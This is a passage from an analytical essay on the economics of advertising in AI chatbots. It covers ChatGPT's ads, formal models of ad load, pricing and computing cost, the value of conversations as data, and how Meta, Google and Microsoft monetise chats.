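So far, ChatGPT's ads are much closer to search ads. Before they appeared, the investment firm a16z classed them as search and intent-based advertising, giving hotel recommendations for a trip as an example. Travel questions drew the most ads in Wired's test. In Adthena's data, ads appeared most often on queries about logistics (12.41%), home and garden (11.99%) and beauty (10.03%), and retail received 39% of all ads although it accounted for 24% of queries. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which requires OpenAI to disclose more about its advertising.

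Ads reportedly appear in first responses as well as after extended conversations, according to The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way*. If the first answer can carry an ad, OpenAI has less to gain from prolonging the conversation.

OpenAI says it won't show ads near discussions of mental health. People who confide in a chatbot about loneliness or depression are among those critics of engagement worry about most, and if OpenAI's software recognizes the topic correctly, their conversations about it earn nothing from advertising however long they last. OpenAI can change this policy, and it wrote in its launch announcement about expanding "as safeguards mature".

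It is unclear how much buying intent ChatGPT attracts. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many "search-like" queries as Google, which von Hoffman calculates is more than 1 trillion a year. That would be about 2.7 billion a day, nearly as many as all the messages ChatGPT received daily in August 2025, so either use has grown a great deal since then or OpenAI defines a search broadly. SEOClarity, a search marketing company, estimates about 375 billion a year. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an earlier paper by Kaiser and Schulze, suggests that little of this use had led to purchases. Over twelve months, 973 shops recorded just over 50,000 sales from unpaid ChatGPT visits, compared with 164 million from traditional channels.

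If only a small share of messages show enough buying intent to carry a well-paid ad, a company might want its chatbot to steer other conversations toward products. For example, the chatbot could ask a user who complains of sleeping badly how old their mattress is. This could be profitable even if the conversation got no longer. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* cites a related concern from an early paper by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". With search-style ads, slanted advice is a more direct danger than prolonged conversation.

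Longer conversations about shopping can also bring in more ad revenue. OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT, whereas they give a search engine only a few keywords. It promises that ads will reach people while they explore, compare and decide. Someone who has mentioned a budget, two children and a dislike of flying is worth more to a travel company than someone who has typed "family holiday". Each follow-up question adds detail and another place for an ad. OpenAI could therefore profit from having ChatGPT ask more questions about a planned purchase, and many users would find those questions helpful.

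In some ways, ChatGPT's ads are more like ads in a feed. Advertisers who pay per thousand views pay whether or not anyone clicks, so OpenAI earns more by finding more places to show their ads. When past chats help determine which ad appears, the choice doesn't have to depend entirely on the current message. Taken far enough, this would let OpenAI show an ad for running shoes to someone it knows is a runner while they are asking about something else.

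Some of the visual ads that OpenAI introduced in October 2026 appear while ChatGPT generates an image, when the user has nothing to do but wait, much like commercials before an online video. The ads may still relate to the requested image, but advertisers can learn little about what someone wants to buy from a request for a drawing of a dragon. For now, the cost of generating images limits the appeal of these ads. A 1,000-token image would cost 3 cents at OpenAI's list price, so an ad would have to sell for $30 per thousand views just to cover the image, which is within the range reported for ordinary ads in April. If images became ten times cheaper and ad prices held, most of that revenue would be profit, and OpenAI would have a reason to encourage people to make images they didn't particularly need.

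ChatGPT's heaviest users tend to be on paid plans without ads, according to Enders Analysis, a media research firm cited by Goodie. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, six times what OpenAI hopes to earn in ads from a free user in 2030. As long as that difference lasts, OpenAI should want to sell heavy free users a subscription rather than keep showing them ads, and the ads give those users another reason to pay. OpenAI would have a much stronger incentive to fill long sessions with ads if it extended them to Plus, because people who already spend hours a day with ChatGPT are more likely to be on that plan.

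## What economic models predict when computing gets cheaper

In *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005), Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate modeled ad-funded broadcasters whose viewers dislike ads. Each extra ad brings in money but drives away part of the audience. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) covers companies that serve two groups at once, such as viewers and advertisers. Such a company may charge one group very little because that group attracts the other, which pays.

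Serving one more viewer costs a broadcaster nothing, so models of broadcasting can leave that cost out. Two papers from 2026 include the cost of computing in their models of chatbot companies. In both, a company has reasons to show fewer ads as computing gets cheaper, contrary to what critics of the attention economy would expect.

### Choosing quality, ads and price together

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, dated October 2026, Yuhang Ji, Fasheng Xu and Tianjun Feng model a chatbot company with no rivals. The company offers a menu of plans and sets the quality, ad load and price of each. Quality, q, covers anything that takes more computing, such as a better model, longer reasoning or a larger usage allowance. The ad load, α, runs from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the most the product can carry). Users differ only in how much they value quality, θ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company can't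 observe θ, so it has to let users choose their own plans.

Supplying quality q costs βq²/2. Twice the quality therefore costs four times as much, and cheaper computing means a lower β. Ads make the service less useful, perhaps because users trust the answers less or hold back personal details. A user gets a benefit of θq(1 − δα) minus the price, so δ is the share of the quality lost when the ad load is at its maximum. The company's ad revenue from that user is

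λqα + r̄(α − α²/2)

The r̄ term comes from showing ads at all, and each additional ad adds less. The λ term rises with the chatbot's quality, on the theory that people reveal more about what they want to buy when the chatbot is good. Ji and colleagues assume this link because the studies they review don't measure it.

The company's main difficulty is that people leave the expensive plans when a cheap one is good enough. If it improves the free plan, it has to lower the price of the ad-free plan to keep its subscribers there. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, found some evidence of this in four experiments with 1,063 participants. Adding one ad-supported plan to a choice between a free plan and a full subscription encouraged free users to move up, but it also led paying subscribers to move down. With two ad-supported plans, free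 users still moved up and subscribers mostly stayed on the full subscription. The experiments measured intentions, and actual subscribers may be slower to switch.

In the model, the most profitable menu divides users into up to four groups. The boundaries between them lie at these values of θ:

- ½ − λ/(2(1 − δ)), above which users get a useful service
- ½ + λ/(2δ), above which the company starts to reduce the ad load
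- [2δ + λ + √(λ² + 4δβr̄)]/(4δ), above which there are no ads

With δ = 0.5, λ = 0.1, r̄ = 0.2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.87. These parameter values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. The table shows what each group gets.

| Value placed on quality (θ) | Share of users | Ad load | Quality supplied | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
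| 0.40–0.60 | 20% | 1 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.87 | 27% | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.56 |
| Above 0.87 | 13% | 0 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.80 |

People with θ below 0.40 see ads on a minimal service that is worth nothing to them. The first bit of extra quality would cost almost nothing to supply, but for someone at θ = 0.3, each unit of quality would add 0.1 in ad revenue and lose the company 0.2 in subscription revenue, mostly because it would have to charge less for the better plans.

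Without advertising, the same company would offer nothing to users below θ = 0.5. Ads pay for a useful service for people between 0.40 and 0.50, and everyone between 0.40 and 0.60 is better off. Everyone above 0.60 is worse off. A user at θ = 0.8 gets a quality of 0.5 with half the maximum ad load, compared with 0.6 and no ads if the company sold only subscriptions. A user at θ = 0.9 gets the same ad-free service in both cases but pays 0.61 instead of 0.56, because ads make the lower plans worse and the company can charge more to people who want to avoid them.

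### Better service, fewer ads and sometimes more ad revenue

When computing gets cheaper in this model, the company improves its service and never raises anyone's ad load. Users on partly ad-supported plans see fewer ads, because ads now detract from a more valuable service and the company can charge more by removing them. No user ends up worse off, and the company's profit doesn't fall. The next table applies this to the same example.

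| β | Users without ads | Average ad load | Quality at θ = 0.5 | Total ad revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.093 |

Halving the cost of computing reduces ad revenue by about 6%, because more people stop seeing ads. At a tenth of the original cost, ad revenue is about 3% higher than at the start, even though the average user sees fewer ads. The increase comes from people between 0.40 and 0.60, who still see a full load of ads but get service that is ten times better, which makes each ad they see more valuable. At a hundredth of the original cost, ad revenue roughly triples.

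That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that ads gain value in direct proportion to quality. A chatbot that is already good at working out which running shoes someone wants can't get ten times better at it. Ji and colleagues tried a version in which the gains from quality shrink and eventually stop. In that version, with a different set of parameter values, halving β raised total ad revenue by 3.6%. So ad revenue can rise with fewer ads even when the gains from quality are limited, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

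Two other effects matter for the claim that cheap computing removes a company's restraint. Halving β doubles the quality of a plan that has no ads or a full ad load. At a given β, cost rises with the square of quality, so the company ends up spending twice as much on computing for each of those users. OpenAI has similarly spent some of its savings on better models. In the model, the maximum possible quality also rises as β falls. If quality had a fixed ceiling, a company that reached it would eventually save money.

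In the model, the 40% of users who get nothing useful still get nothing however cheap computing becomes. The company withholds service from them to protect its subscription prices, so β doesn't appear in the formula for the group's boundary. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to lift the cap on free text messages. One possible reason is that OpenAI has rivals, while the model assumes a company without any.

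The model can also lead to something closer to social media, but through higher ad earnings rather than cheaper computing. In a version with three groups of users and a fixed ceiling on quality, Ji and colleagues raise λ, which reflects what ads earn, and hold computing costs constant. At first the company adds a useful ad-supported service for people who had none. As λ rises further, the plans become more alike, until everyone gets the same free plan with the best quality and the most ads. This requires ads to earn more from each unit of quality than the most demanding user would pay for it. ChatGPT seems far from that point, since a Plus subscription brings in many times what ads earn from a free user.

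### When a limit on ads helps users

In the model, a regulatory cap on the ad load would make ad-supported plans more pleasant, so the company would also have to treat subscribers better to keep them from switching to those plans. But the cap would also reduce the ad revenue that pays for service on the lowest-tier plans.

In an example where ads do a lot of damage (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r̄ = 0.18), Ji and colleagues find that a moderate cap on ad load serves users best. Consumer surplus, the total benefit to users minus what they pay, is 0.032 with no cap, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum ad load. The moderate cap is about 18% better for users than a ban and 55% better than no cap.

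A cap between the moderate level and a ban can be worse than either. As the cap tightens below 78%, the company cuts service to people who place little value on quality, until most of them get nothing useful. Tightening the cap further, up to a ban, then helps again because people in the middle of the menu get better service.

The result also depends on the starting point. In the earlier example, where 40% of users get nothing useful, a slight cap would make users worse off overall because it would push a few more people into that group. A cap can never raise the company's profit, and a slight one raises the combined gains of users and the company only if full advertising destroys more than about 96% of the service's value. All these calculations hold the cost of computing fixed, so they don't show whether the best cap gets tighter or looser as β falls.

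The case for a cap also assumes that people notice the harm ads do. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants used a chatbot. They had trouble spotting ads and sometimes preferred answers with hidden ads. If users can't tell that an ad has made the advice worse, they won't switch plans over it, and the company has one less reason to limit ads.

### An ad now or a subscriber later

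*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, a March 2026 paper by Luyang Zhang, Cathy Jiao, Beibei Li and Chenyan Xiong, models individual users over time. In each period, a free user asks one question, and the company decides whether to include an ad in its reply. The user then either reads the reply or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival chatbot.

The model keeps two running totals for each user: good experience with the product and ad exposure. Reading ad-free replies adds to good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay. Once good experience is high enough, the user subscribes. Reading replies with ads adds to ad exposure, which makes the user more likely to leave for good. Ad exposure also lowers the good experience needed to subscribe, because some people will pay to get rid of ads.

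The company's best policy is to show an ad only if the expected ad revenue is at least as large as the future profit it gives up by not sending an ad-free reply. If an ad earns 2.5 cents when the user reads the reply, and 80% of users do, its expected revenue is 2 cents. If a new subscriber is worth $250, the ad-free reply is the better choice if it raises the chance of a subscription by more than one in 12,500. The company should therefore show ads on questions that advertisers pay well for, and leave them out for users who hate ads or are close to subscribing. A company that cares more about future profit will show fewer ads.

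Cheaper computing has two opposite effects on whether a company shows an ad to a user who needs only one more ad-free reply to subscribe. If free replies get cheaper, the company has less reason to hurry the user off the free plan, so it has more reason to show the ad. If paid replies get cheaper, a subscriber becomes more profitable, so the company has more reason to give the ad-free reply.

To see how large these effects can be, suppose the company values each period's profit at 95% of the previous period's, as in the paper's simulations. Suppose also that subscribers never leave, and that a user who sees the ad never subscribes but has an 80% chance of returning each period. The table shows the company's total savings, in cents, if a reply becomes 1 cent cheaper.

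| What gets cheaper | Saving if it sends the ad-free reply | Saving if it shows the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Free replies only | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Paid replies only | 19.0 | 0 |
| Both | 20.0 | 4.2 |

When both kinds of reply get cheaper by the same amount, the effect on subscribers is larger because the company expects to serve a subscriber for much longer. If 5.5% of subscribers left for good each period, the 19 cents would shrink to about 9 cents, still more than twice the 4.2 cents. A general fall in costs therefore gives the company more reason to turn this user into a subscriber. But if a company moves free chat to a very cheap model and keeps an expensive one for subscribers, only the first row applies, and the user is more likely to see an ad.

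### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the market with 500 invented users over 20 periods. They compared the best policy with always showing ads, never showing them, and a policy chosen by looking only one period ahead. Always showing ads brought in money early but drove users away and slowed subscription growth. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but lost money at first. The best policy was to send mostly ad-free replies and save ads for questions where they paid well.

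They then changed one condition at a time, with 300 users and five runs per setting. The table gives the averages, with profit in arbitrary units. The last two columns describe the best policy.

| Condition | Profit, best policy | Profit, always ads | Profit, never ads | Ad-free replies | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing expensive | 5.13 | 1.36 | 3.62 | 64% | 196 |
| Computing cheap | 8.16 | 1.36 | 7.30 | 93% | 243 |
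| Users dislike ads strongly | 9.19 | 1.40 | 8.42 | 92% | 260 |
| Users tolerate ads | 3.65 | 1.41 | 2.27 | 87% | 217 |
| Questions valuable to advertisers | 3.85 | 1.83 | 2.34 | 87% | 130 |
| Questions of little value to advertisers | 7.22 | 0.82 | 7.04 | 92% | 285 |
| Strong rivals | 5.20 | 1.34 | 4.16 | 84% | 196 |
| Weaker rivals | 6.03 | 1.35 | 4.97 | 86% | 223 |

The simulation exaggerates how much cheaper computing favors ad-free replies. In the top two rows, the share of ad-free replies rises from 64% to 93% when the cost of a reply falls from 1.3 to 0.5. But in the simulation, the company pays for computing only when it sends an ad-free reply, which is why the profit from always showing ads is 1.36 at either cost. In the theory, the company pays for computing both kinds of reply. A real chatbot company does too, because it has to compute the answer whether or not an ad appears below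 it.

The rows on advertiser value are odd too, because the company's profit falls from 7.22 to 3.85 as its ads become more valuable. A company that can choose freely between ads and ad-free replies shouldn't earn less when its ads are worth more. Zhang and colleagues explain that low ad revenue makes it cheaper to invest in winning subscribers, but the simulation must also be changing how users respond to ad-free replies. Even under the policy of never showing ads, 292 of the 300 users subscribed when their questions had little value to advertisers, and only 156 did when the questions were valuable.

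The rows on users' dislike of ads are easier to accept. The company earns far more from people who hate ads because they subscribe sooner. A company could therefore profit from making its free plan annoying, as long as people respond by paying rather than leaving.

### What rivals change

Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that competition leads a chatbot company to show fewer ads. When rival chatbots improve, fewer people read a reply with an ad, so the ad earns less, and the company should keep ads for the questions that advertisers value most. This result depends partly on their assumption that the long-term advantage of ad-free replies doesn't shrink as rivals improve. Their simulation doesn't support the result. With strong rivals, the company's best policy was to send slightly fewer ad-free replies (84%, compared with 86%), and it earned less and won fewer subscribers.

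Ji and colleagues approximate competition by having the company maximize its profit plus a fraction, κ, of the benefit to users. At κ = 0 the company acts as a monopolist, and at κ = 1 it weighs users' gains equally with its own. In the earlier example, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the share of people who get nothing useful from 40% to 20% and raises the share who see no ads from 13% to 17%. At κ = 1, everyone gets some useful service and 26% see no ads. Competition could therefore bring useful service to the worst-served users, which cheaper computing alone never does in this model.

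This is a rough substitute for real competition. In the calculation, rivals don't lower their prices or copy features, and nobody uses two chatbots at once. In both papers, companies also compete only by giving good answers and showing few ads. The models leave out other ways chatbot companies can compete, such as making a product that people grow attached to.

### Messages that do nothing for the user

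Neither model can test the main warning about engagement, because neither lets the company make people use the product more without making it better for them. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, users choose a plan but not how many messages to send. The company can earn more from ads by raising quality, which users want, or by showing more ads, which they dislike. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, every active free user asks one question per period, so the company can't prolong a conversation. The model also treats a reply that flatters the user the same as one that helps.

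Both papers also assume that users judge the service correctly, so someone who returns every night to a chatbot that is bad for them would count as a satisfied customer. Neither model gives conversations any value as data or includes a chip shortage that would make a free reply displace paid work, and these omissions affect the results on cost. Ji and colleagues also assume that the company keeps to its announced plans. They point out that users can't easily check whether an answer has been slanted toward a sponsor, so a company might quietly slant answers more than it promised.

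Several related models come closer in some respects. According to the literature review in *Monetizing Intelligence*, Gutt, Mehta and Quinn (2026) let users choose how much to consume and let the company set fees and ad loads, but hold content quality fixed. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2026) work out the best menu of token budgets for a company that sells access to language models and shows no ads. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2023) study pricing when use brings the seller extra revenue, as with ads. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), the platform decides how many items of content each user gets and which ads to attach to them. More content makes room for more ads, but users still want the content.

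The economic model closest to engagement-maximizing design may be the one in *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026), in which a company charges by the token and sets a default amount of reasoning for each answer. The user can accept the default, change it or leave. More reasoning can make the answer more accurate, but it also takes longer and costs more. At any given price, the user will accept either no default or any default within a range. A company that profits from each token would presumably prefer a default near the top of that range, which can raise use above what the user would have chosen. However, the model covers metered reasoning, not long conversations on a free plan.

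A simple addition to the model of Ji and colleagues shows what could change if a company had this kind of choice in ordinary chat. Suppose it can stretch a user's conversations by n messages that do nothing for the user. Each one earns a in ad revenue and costs c to serve, and users get more and more irritated as n grows, which costs the company kn²/2 in lost business. The extra profit is then

n(a − c) − kn²/2

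As in the earlier break-even calculation, padding is profitable only when the cost of a reply, c, is less than the ad revenue per message, a. The most profitable amount of padding is then n = (a − c)/k, which grows as computing gets cheaper. With ad revenue of 0.1 cents per message, a company would pad twice as much if a reply cost almost nothing as it would if a reply cost 0.05 cents.

The same fall in cost could therefore improve the service, reduce the number of ads and make conversations longer than they need to be, but these effects would reach different people. Cheaper computing moves more users into the group that sees no ads, and the company has no advertising reason to waste their time. In the worked example, however, the 60% of users who value quality least keep a full ad load no matter how cheap computing becomes, and the needlessly long conversations would mainly affect them.

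## What conversations are worth as data and to a company's other products

In the break-even examples so far, d, the data value of a message, has been zero. But a company can use a message to train models, learn which replies people prefer, build a memory of the user, or help choose which ads to show. Memory adds value mainly through V·r, because it makes the user more likely to stay.

### Four uses of a conversation

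Of the uses for conversations, training text gives a company the least reason to seek more messages. If messages average 100 tokens, ChatGPT's users were typing about 300 billion tokens a day in August 2025, or 15 trillion in 50 days. That is about as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. The replies add little, since the model wrote them itself. Each additional token also helps less than the one before. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a model's error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts that part by about 18%, and after a tenfold increase, one more token helps only about a nineteenth as much as before. Their estimate was for varied text, so the value of extra text probably falls faster when many messages make similar requests, such as for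 a birthday poem.

Chatbot companies learn which replies people like from explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and from behavior, such as a user asking the same question again. If a company shows people two versions of a reply and counts which they choose, the standard error of each version's share is about 0.5 percentage points after 10,000 choices and 0.05 after a million. ChatGPT could collect a million choices in a day if one message in 3,000 produced one. More feedback on common requests is then nearly worthless, although feedback on a rare language or an unusual legal question may still be scarce.

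A chatbot's memory of a user improves its later replies to that user, and the company can't replace it with other people's chats. A person's job, family and allergies matter a great deal to the quality of the answers, but most people can explain these in a few messages, after which the company mostly needs updates.

Conversations help with ad targeting because people say what they want. Meta (2025), in an engineering post about its ad models, reports that users interact with ads billions of times a day, but that informative events such as clicks and purchases are very sparse. A message about wanting to take up hiking is much clearer evidence of interest than a pause over a photo of a mountain. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, argue that users reveal much finer detail about themselves to AI systems than to search engines or social media. But the tenth message about hiking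 adds little information to the first unless it mentions a budget or a date.

These uses can conflict. Wu and Bao warn that if a company puts sponsored content in replies and then trains on users' reactions to those replies, the model may keep favoring the sponsor after the campaign ends. If the company deletes the sponsored parts before training, users seem to be responding to text that isn't there, which can teach the model to make things up. OpenAI avoids most of this problem by keeping ads outside the answer.

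### What an ordinary chat might sell for

There is no good public estimate of what a consumer chat is worth for training. The nearest market price may be the one for Reddit's posts, which are also informal conversation. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on them. In August 2025, ChatGPT was receiving messages at a rate of roughly 1.1 trillion a year. Spread over that many messages, $60 million is about 0.005 cents each, which is 1% of the half-cent cost in the worked example and about a quarter of the list price of a short answer from GPT-6 Luna.

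The comparison is rough because Google bought access to public posts that other companies could also license, while OpenAI's chats are private and show how people respond to its own model. If that made them ten times as valuable, d would be 0.05 cents, which is a tenth of the cost in the worked example but more than twice Luna's price. These figures are averages, and the next message is worth less than the average one.

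AI companies pay far more for expert work. Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Some of its customers already had billions of free chats to train on, so they evidently didn't consider chats a good substitute for expert work.

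Records of agents at work are probably also worth more as training data than small talk. When a coding agent tries to fix a bug, the developer can run the program to see whether it worked. Nobody can check a chat about a bad day in the same way, and the user's satisfaction may only show that the reply was flattering. A company that wanted conversations mainly for training would therefore gain more from attracting programmers than from prolonging chats with lonely people.

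### What companies may do with consumer chats

Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest sign that consumer chats are worth something for training. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that the company didn't train its models on them until 2025. That August, it asked Claude's users to decide whether it could. The deadline was moved from September 28 to October 8, after which people had to choose to keep using Claude. The terms cover new and resumed chats and coding sessions, so adding one message to an old conversation can make it available for training. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for five years (Anthropic, 2025). An earlier policy update had set the default at 30 days.

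Anthropic said it changed its consumer terms to allow training on user data because real conversations give "valuable insights on which responses are most useful", quoted by meetpateltech in *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*. It gave debugging code as an example. The change doesn't apply to its commercial services. Anthropic sells no ads in Claude, so it can't have wanted the chats for ad targeting.

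OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and since February 2026 it has also been able to use past chats to choose ads. Google uses Gemini chats to improve its services if users leave their activity setting on. In August 2025 it announced that from September 2 it would use a sample of their uploaded files and photos for this too. It also introduced temporary chats, which it keeps for up to 72 hours and doesn't use for training or personalization.

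Meta has gone furthest in using chats outside the chatbot. It trains on people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, and since December 16, 2025, it has used them in most regions to choose posts, videos and ads on its other apps. For example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots (Meta, 2025). Users can't opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025), but Meta doesn't combine WhatsApp chats with activity on its other apps unless the user has linked the accounts. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Instagram's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

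Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to show ads. Its list doesn't include loneliness or relationship trouble, and the commitment doesn't cover recommended posts. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* (2025), 36 organizations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising.

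In the second quarter of 2026, Meta added an incognito mode to WhatsApp and the Meta AI app for conversations that Meta can't see. Meta has also said that users of Muse, the personal agent it launched in August 2026, will be able to choose whether to connect it to their ads and feeds.

### Memory as a reason to stay

A switching cost is the money, time or trouble it takes to move to a rival. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a chronic illness, a half-finished novel and difficult colleagues would have to explain much of this again to Gemini. Gemini then has to be noticeably better to win that person over. OpenAI raised this switching cost in April 2025, when it let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats. Free users got a lighter version in June.

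A chatbot can build up a detailed history of a user without long sessions. Two questions a day can be enough to do this within months, and each session may get shorter because the chatbot already has the background stored.

A small improvement in retention is worth a lot. If memory cut ChatGPT's monthly loss of subscribers from 5.5% to 5%, the average subscriber would stay for 20 months instead of about 18, adding about $36 in revenue on a $20 monthly plan. If that subscriber sent 600 messages a month and memory added 5,000 tokens of personal history to each, it would use 60 million extra tokens over the 20 months. Those tokens would cost $120 at GPT-6 Sol's standard input price, far more than the gain, but $6 at its cached price or at GPT-6 Luna's standard price. Cheaper computing can therefore make features that tie users to a product profitable without making longer conversations profitable.

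It's unclear how strongly memory ties users to a chatbot, because no public retention figures separate it from the other reasons people stay. The tie is easier to break than the one to a social network, where a person's friends would have to move too. A user can ask a chatbot to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into a rival. In October 2025 Anthropic began letting paying users import memories from ChatGPT and Gemini this way. A short summary may carry over most of what matters, but it won't include every old draft and conversation.

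### What a chat is worth to Meta

Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue from ads on its apps in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). At that rate, its 3.6 billion daily users bring in an average of about $66 each in ads a year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the figure for Americans who use Muse at several hundred dollars. Meta can use a chat to choose the ads in all its apps, so it gains much more than OpenAI from learning the same thing about a user.

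The table shows what Meta and OpenAI would gain if a user's chats made ads 1% more profitable. It uses an assumed figure of $300 a year for an American Muse user. The last two columns compare the gain with the cost of a free ChatGPT user today ($5 a year) and after a fivefold fall ($1 a year).

| Ads shown to | Ad revenue per user per year | Gain from a 1% improvement | Share of a $5 cost | Share of a $1 cost |
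|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free ChatGPT user | $1 | 1 cent | 0.2% | 1% |
| An average user of Meta's apps | $66 | 66 cents | 13% | 66% |
| An American Muse user | $300 | $3 | 60% | 300% |

To cover the full $5 cost through better ads alone, Meta would need to earn about 7.6% more from its average user, but only 1.7% more from its average American user. If the cost were $1, Meta would need to earn 1.5% more from its average user.

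It isn't known whether chats improve ads that much. Meta reported in the same call that better models of its users and ads had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and purchases and other conversions by 15.7%. In early tests, using language models to understand people's preferences raised one kind of conversion on Instagram by 1%. Neither result isolates the effect of what people tell Meta AI. Facebook may already have inferred from the groups someone has joined that they hike, in which case the chat adds nothing.

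Meta could also lose money on its chatbot for longer than OpenAI. If each free user cost $5 a year, a billion of them would cost Meta $5 billion a year, about 2% of its current ad revenue. At the same rate, OpenAI's roughly 1.1 billion nonpaying users would cost it about 11% of its annualized revenue.

Zuckerberg described this strategy on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He called Muse "very compute-intensive to run" and said Meta's core business would allow the company to expand Muse before it made money. He expected Muse's cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, which would make it profitable once its revenue had grown. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in about six weeks.

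Meta's Muse is supposed to be free for most users, with businesses paying a fee on the purchases it helps arrange. More than a quarter of its users already shop with it, and they spend over $200 per purchase on average. If the fee were 2% (Meta hasn't announced a rate), a $200 purchase would bring in $4. Meta would want Muse to complete more purchases, and an hour of chat beforehand would add to its costs without increasing the fee. Transaction fees thus reward much the same behavior as search ads.

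But Meta does restrict access to its most expensive model. Muse Wonder requires a subscription of $20 to $100 a month, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026). Meta also has less spare cash than one might expect from its revenue. It took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), but in the second quarter it had only $784 million in free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment. It spent $31.1 billion that quarter on servers, data centers and other capital investments.

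Ben Thompson's argument that Meta gives up little by using its chips for free chat is also weaker now. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that other companies were offering to buy computing power from Meta at well above what it had paid. By October Meta was building an enterprise business to sell access to its models. Free conversations on Muse now compete with paying customers for computing power, as they do on ChatGPT.

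### Google and Microsoft

Google places ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. According to Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), these ads come from the same campaigns as Google's other search ads and can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside the summary. Google has been more cautious with its Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in the app, and Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of ads there as of May.

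Free Gemini chats can still pay for themselves if they keep people from leaving Google. Search brought in $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*. At that rate, if Gemini kept 1% of search revenue from going to a rival, it would save Google about $2.5 billion a year, enough to serve 500 million users at $5 each.

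Chatbot conversations can also reduce revenue from a company's other products. Someone who asks an ad-free Gemini about hotels may skip a Google search that would have carried several ads. If so, Google loses the ad revenue and also pays for the computing, and cheaper chips reduce only the computing cost. Google therefore has more reason to want Gemini to win users from ChatGPT than to want it to replace Google Search. Even with its search profits, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its cheapest model in October 2026.

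Longer conversations are more clearly profitable in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, which has a billion monthly users. The podcast Mobile Dev Memo calls this kind of search an "engagement sink" because it keeps users on Google instead of sending them to other sites. Google's vice president of ads said on the podcast that longer exchanges provide stronger signals of what people want to buy. This weakens the reassuring comparison between chatbots and search, because Google is finding ways to earn more from longer search sessions, though mainly those that lead toward a purchase.

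Microsoft uses the whole conversation within a session to choose ads for its chatbot, Copilot. The ads appear below the answer, with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation. A user might mention a trip to Norway in one message and feet that get cold in another, which together would justify an ad for winter boots. Extra messages are useful to Microsoft if they add such details. But Microsoft also rents out computing power through its cloud business, so even when each reply costs less, extra messages still use chips it could rent to customers.

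### Longer conversations and new information

When Meta announced that it would use chats to choose ads, an expert predicted that the next step would be bots designed to keep people talking (Roytburg, 2025). This is plausible for Meta, but the value of the data alone isn't enough reason to expect it. Meta gains when a user reveals something new, and a longer conversation doesn't always reveal more. Meta's cheapest way to learn more might be to ask users a few direct questions, or to get more people to use the chatbot once.

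Still, a company can't know in advance which message will reveal something useful, so it may encourage users to keep talking. Suppose one message in 500 reveals a new interest that raises Meta's ad revenue from that user by 50 cents, making the average message worth 0.1 cents as data. Prolonging the conversation loses money if a reply costs 0.5 cents, but at 0.05 cents per reply, Meta gains 0.05 cents from each extra exchange, even without an ad in the chat. OpenAI would need a much larger improvement in its ads to gain the same amount, because it earns little from each free user.

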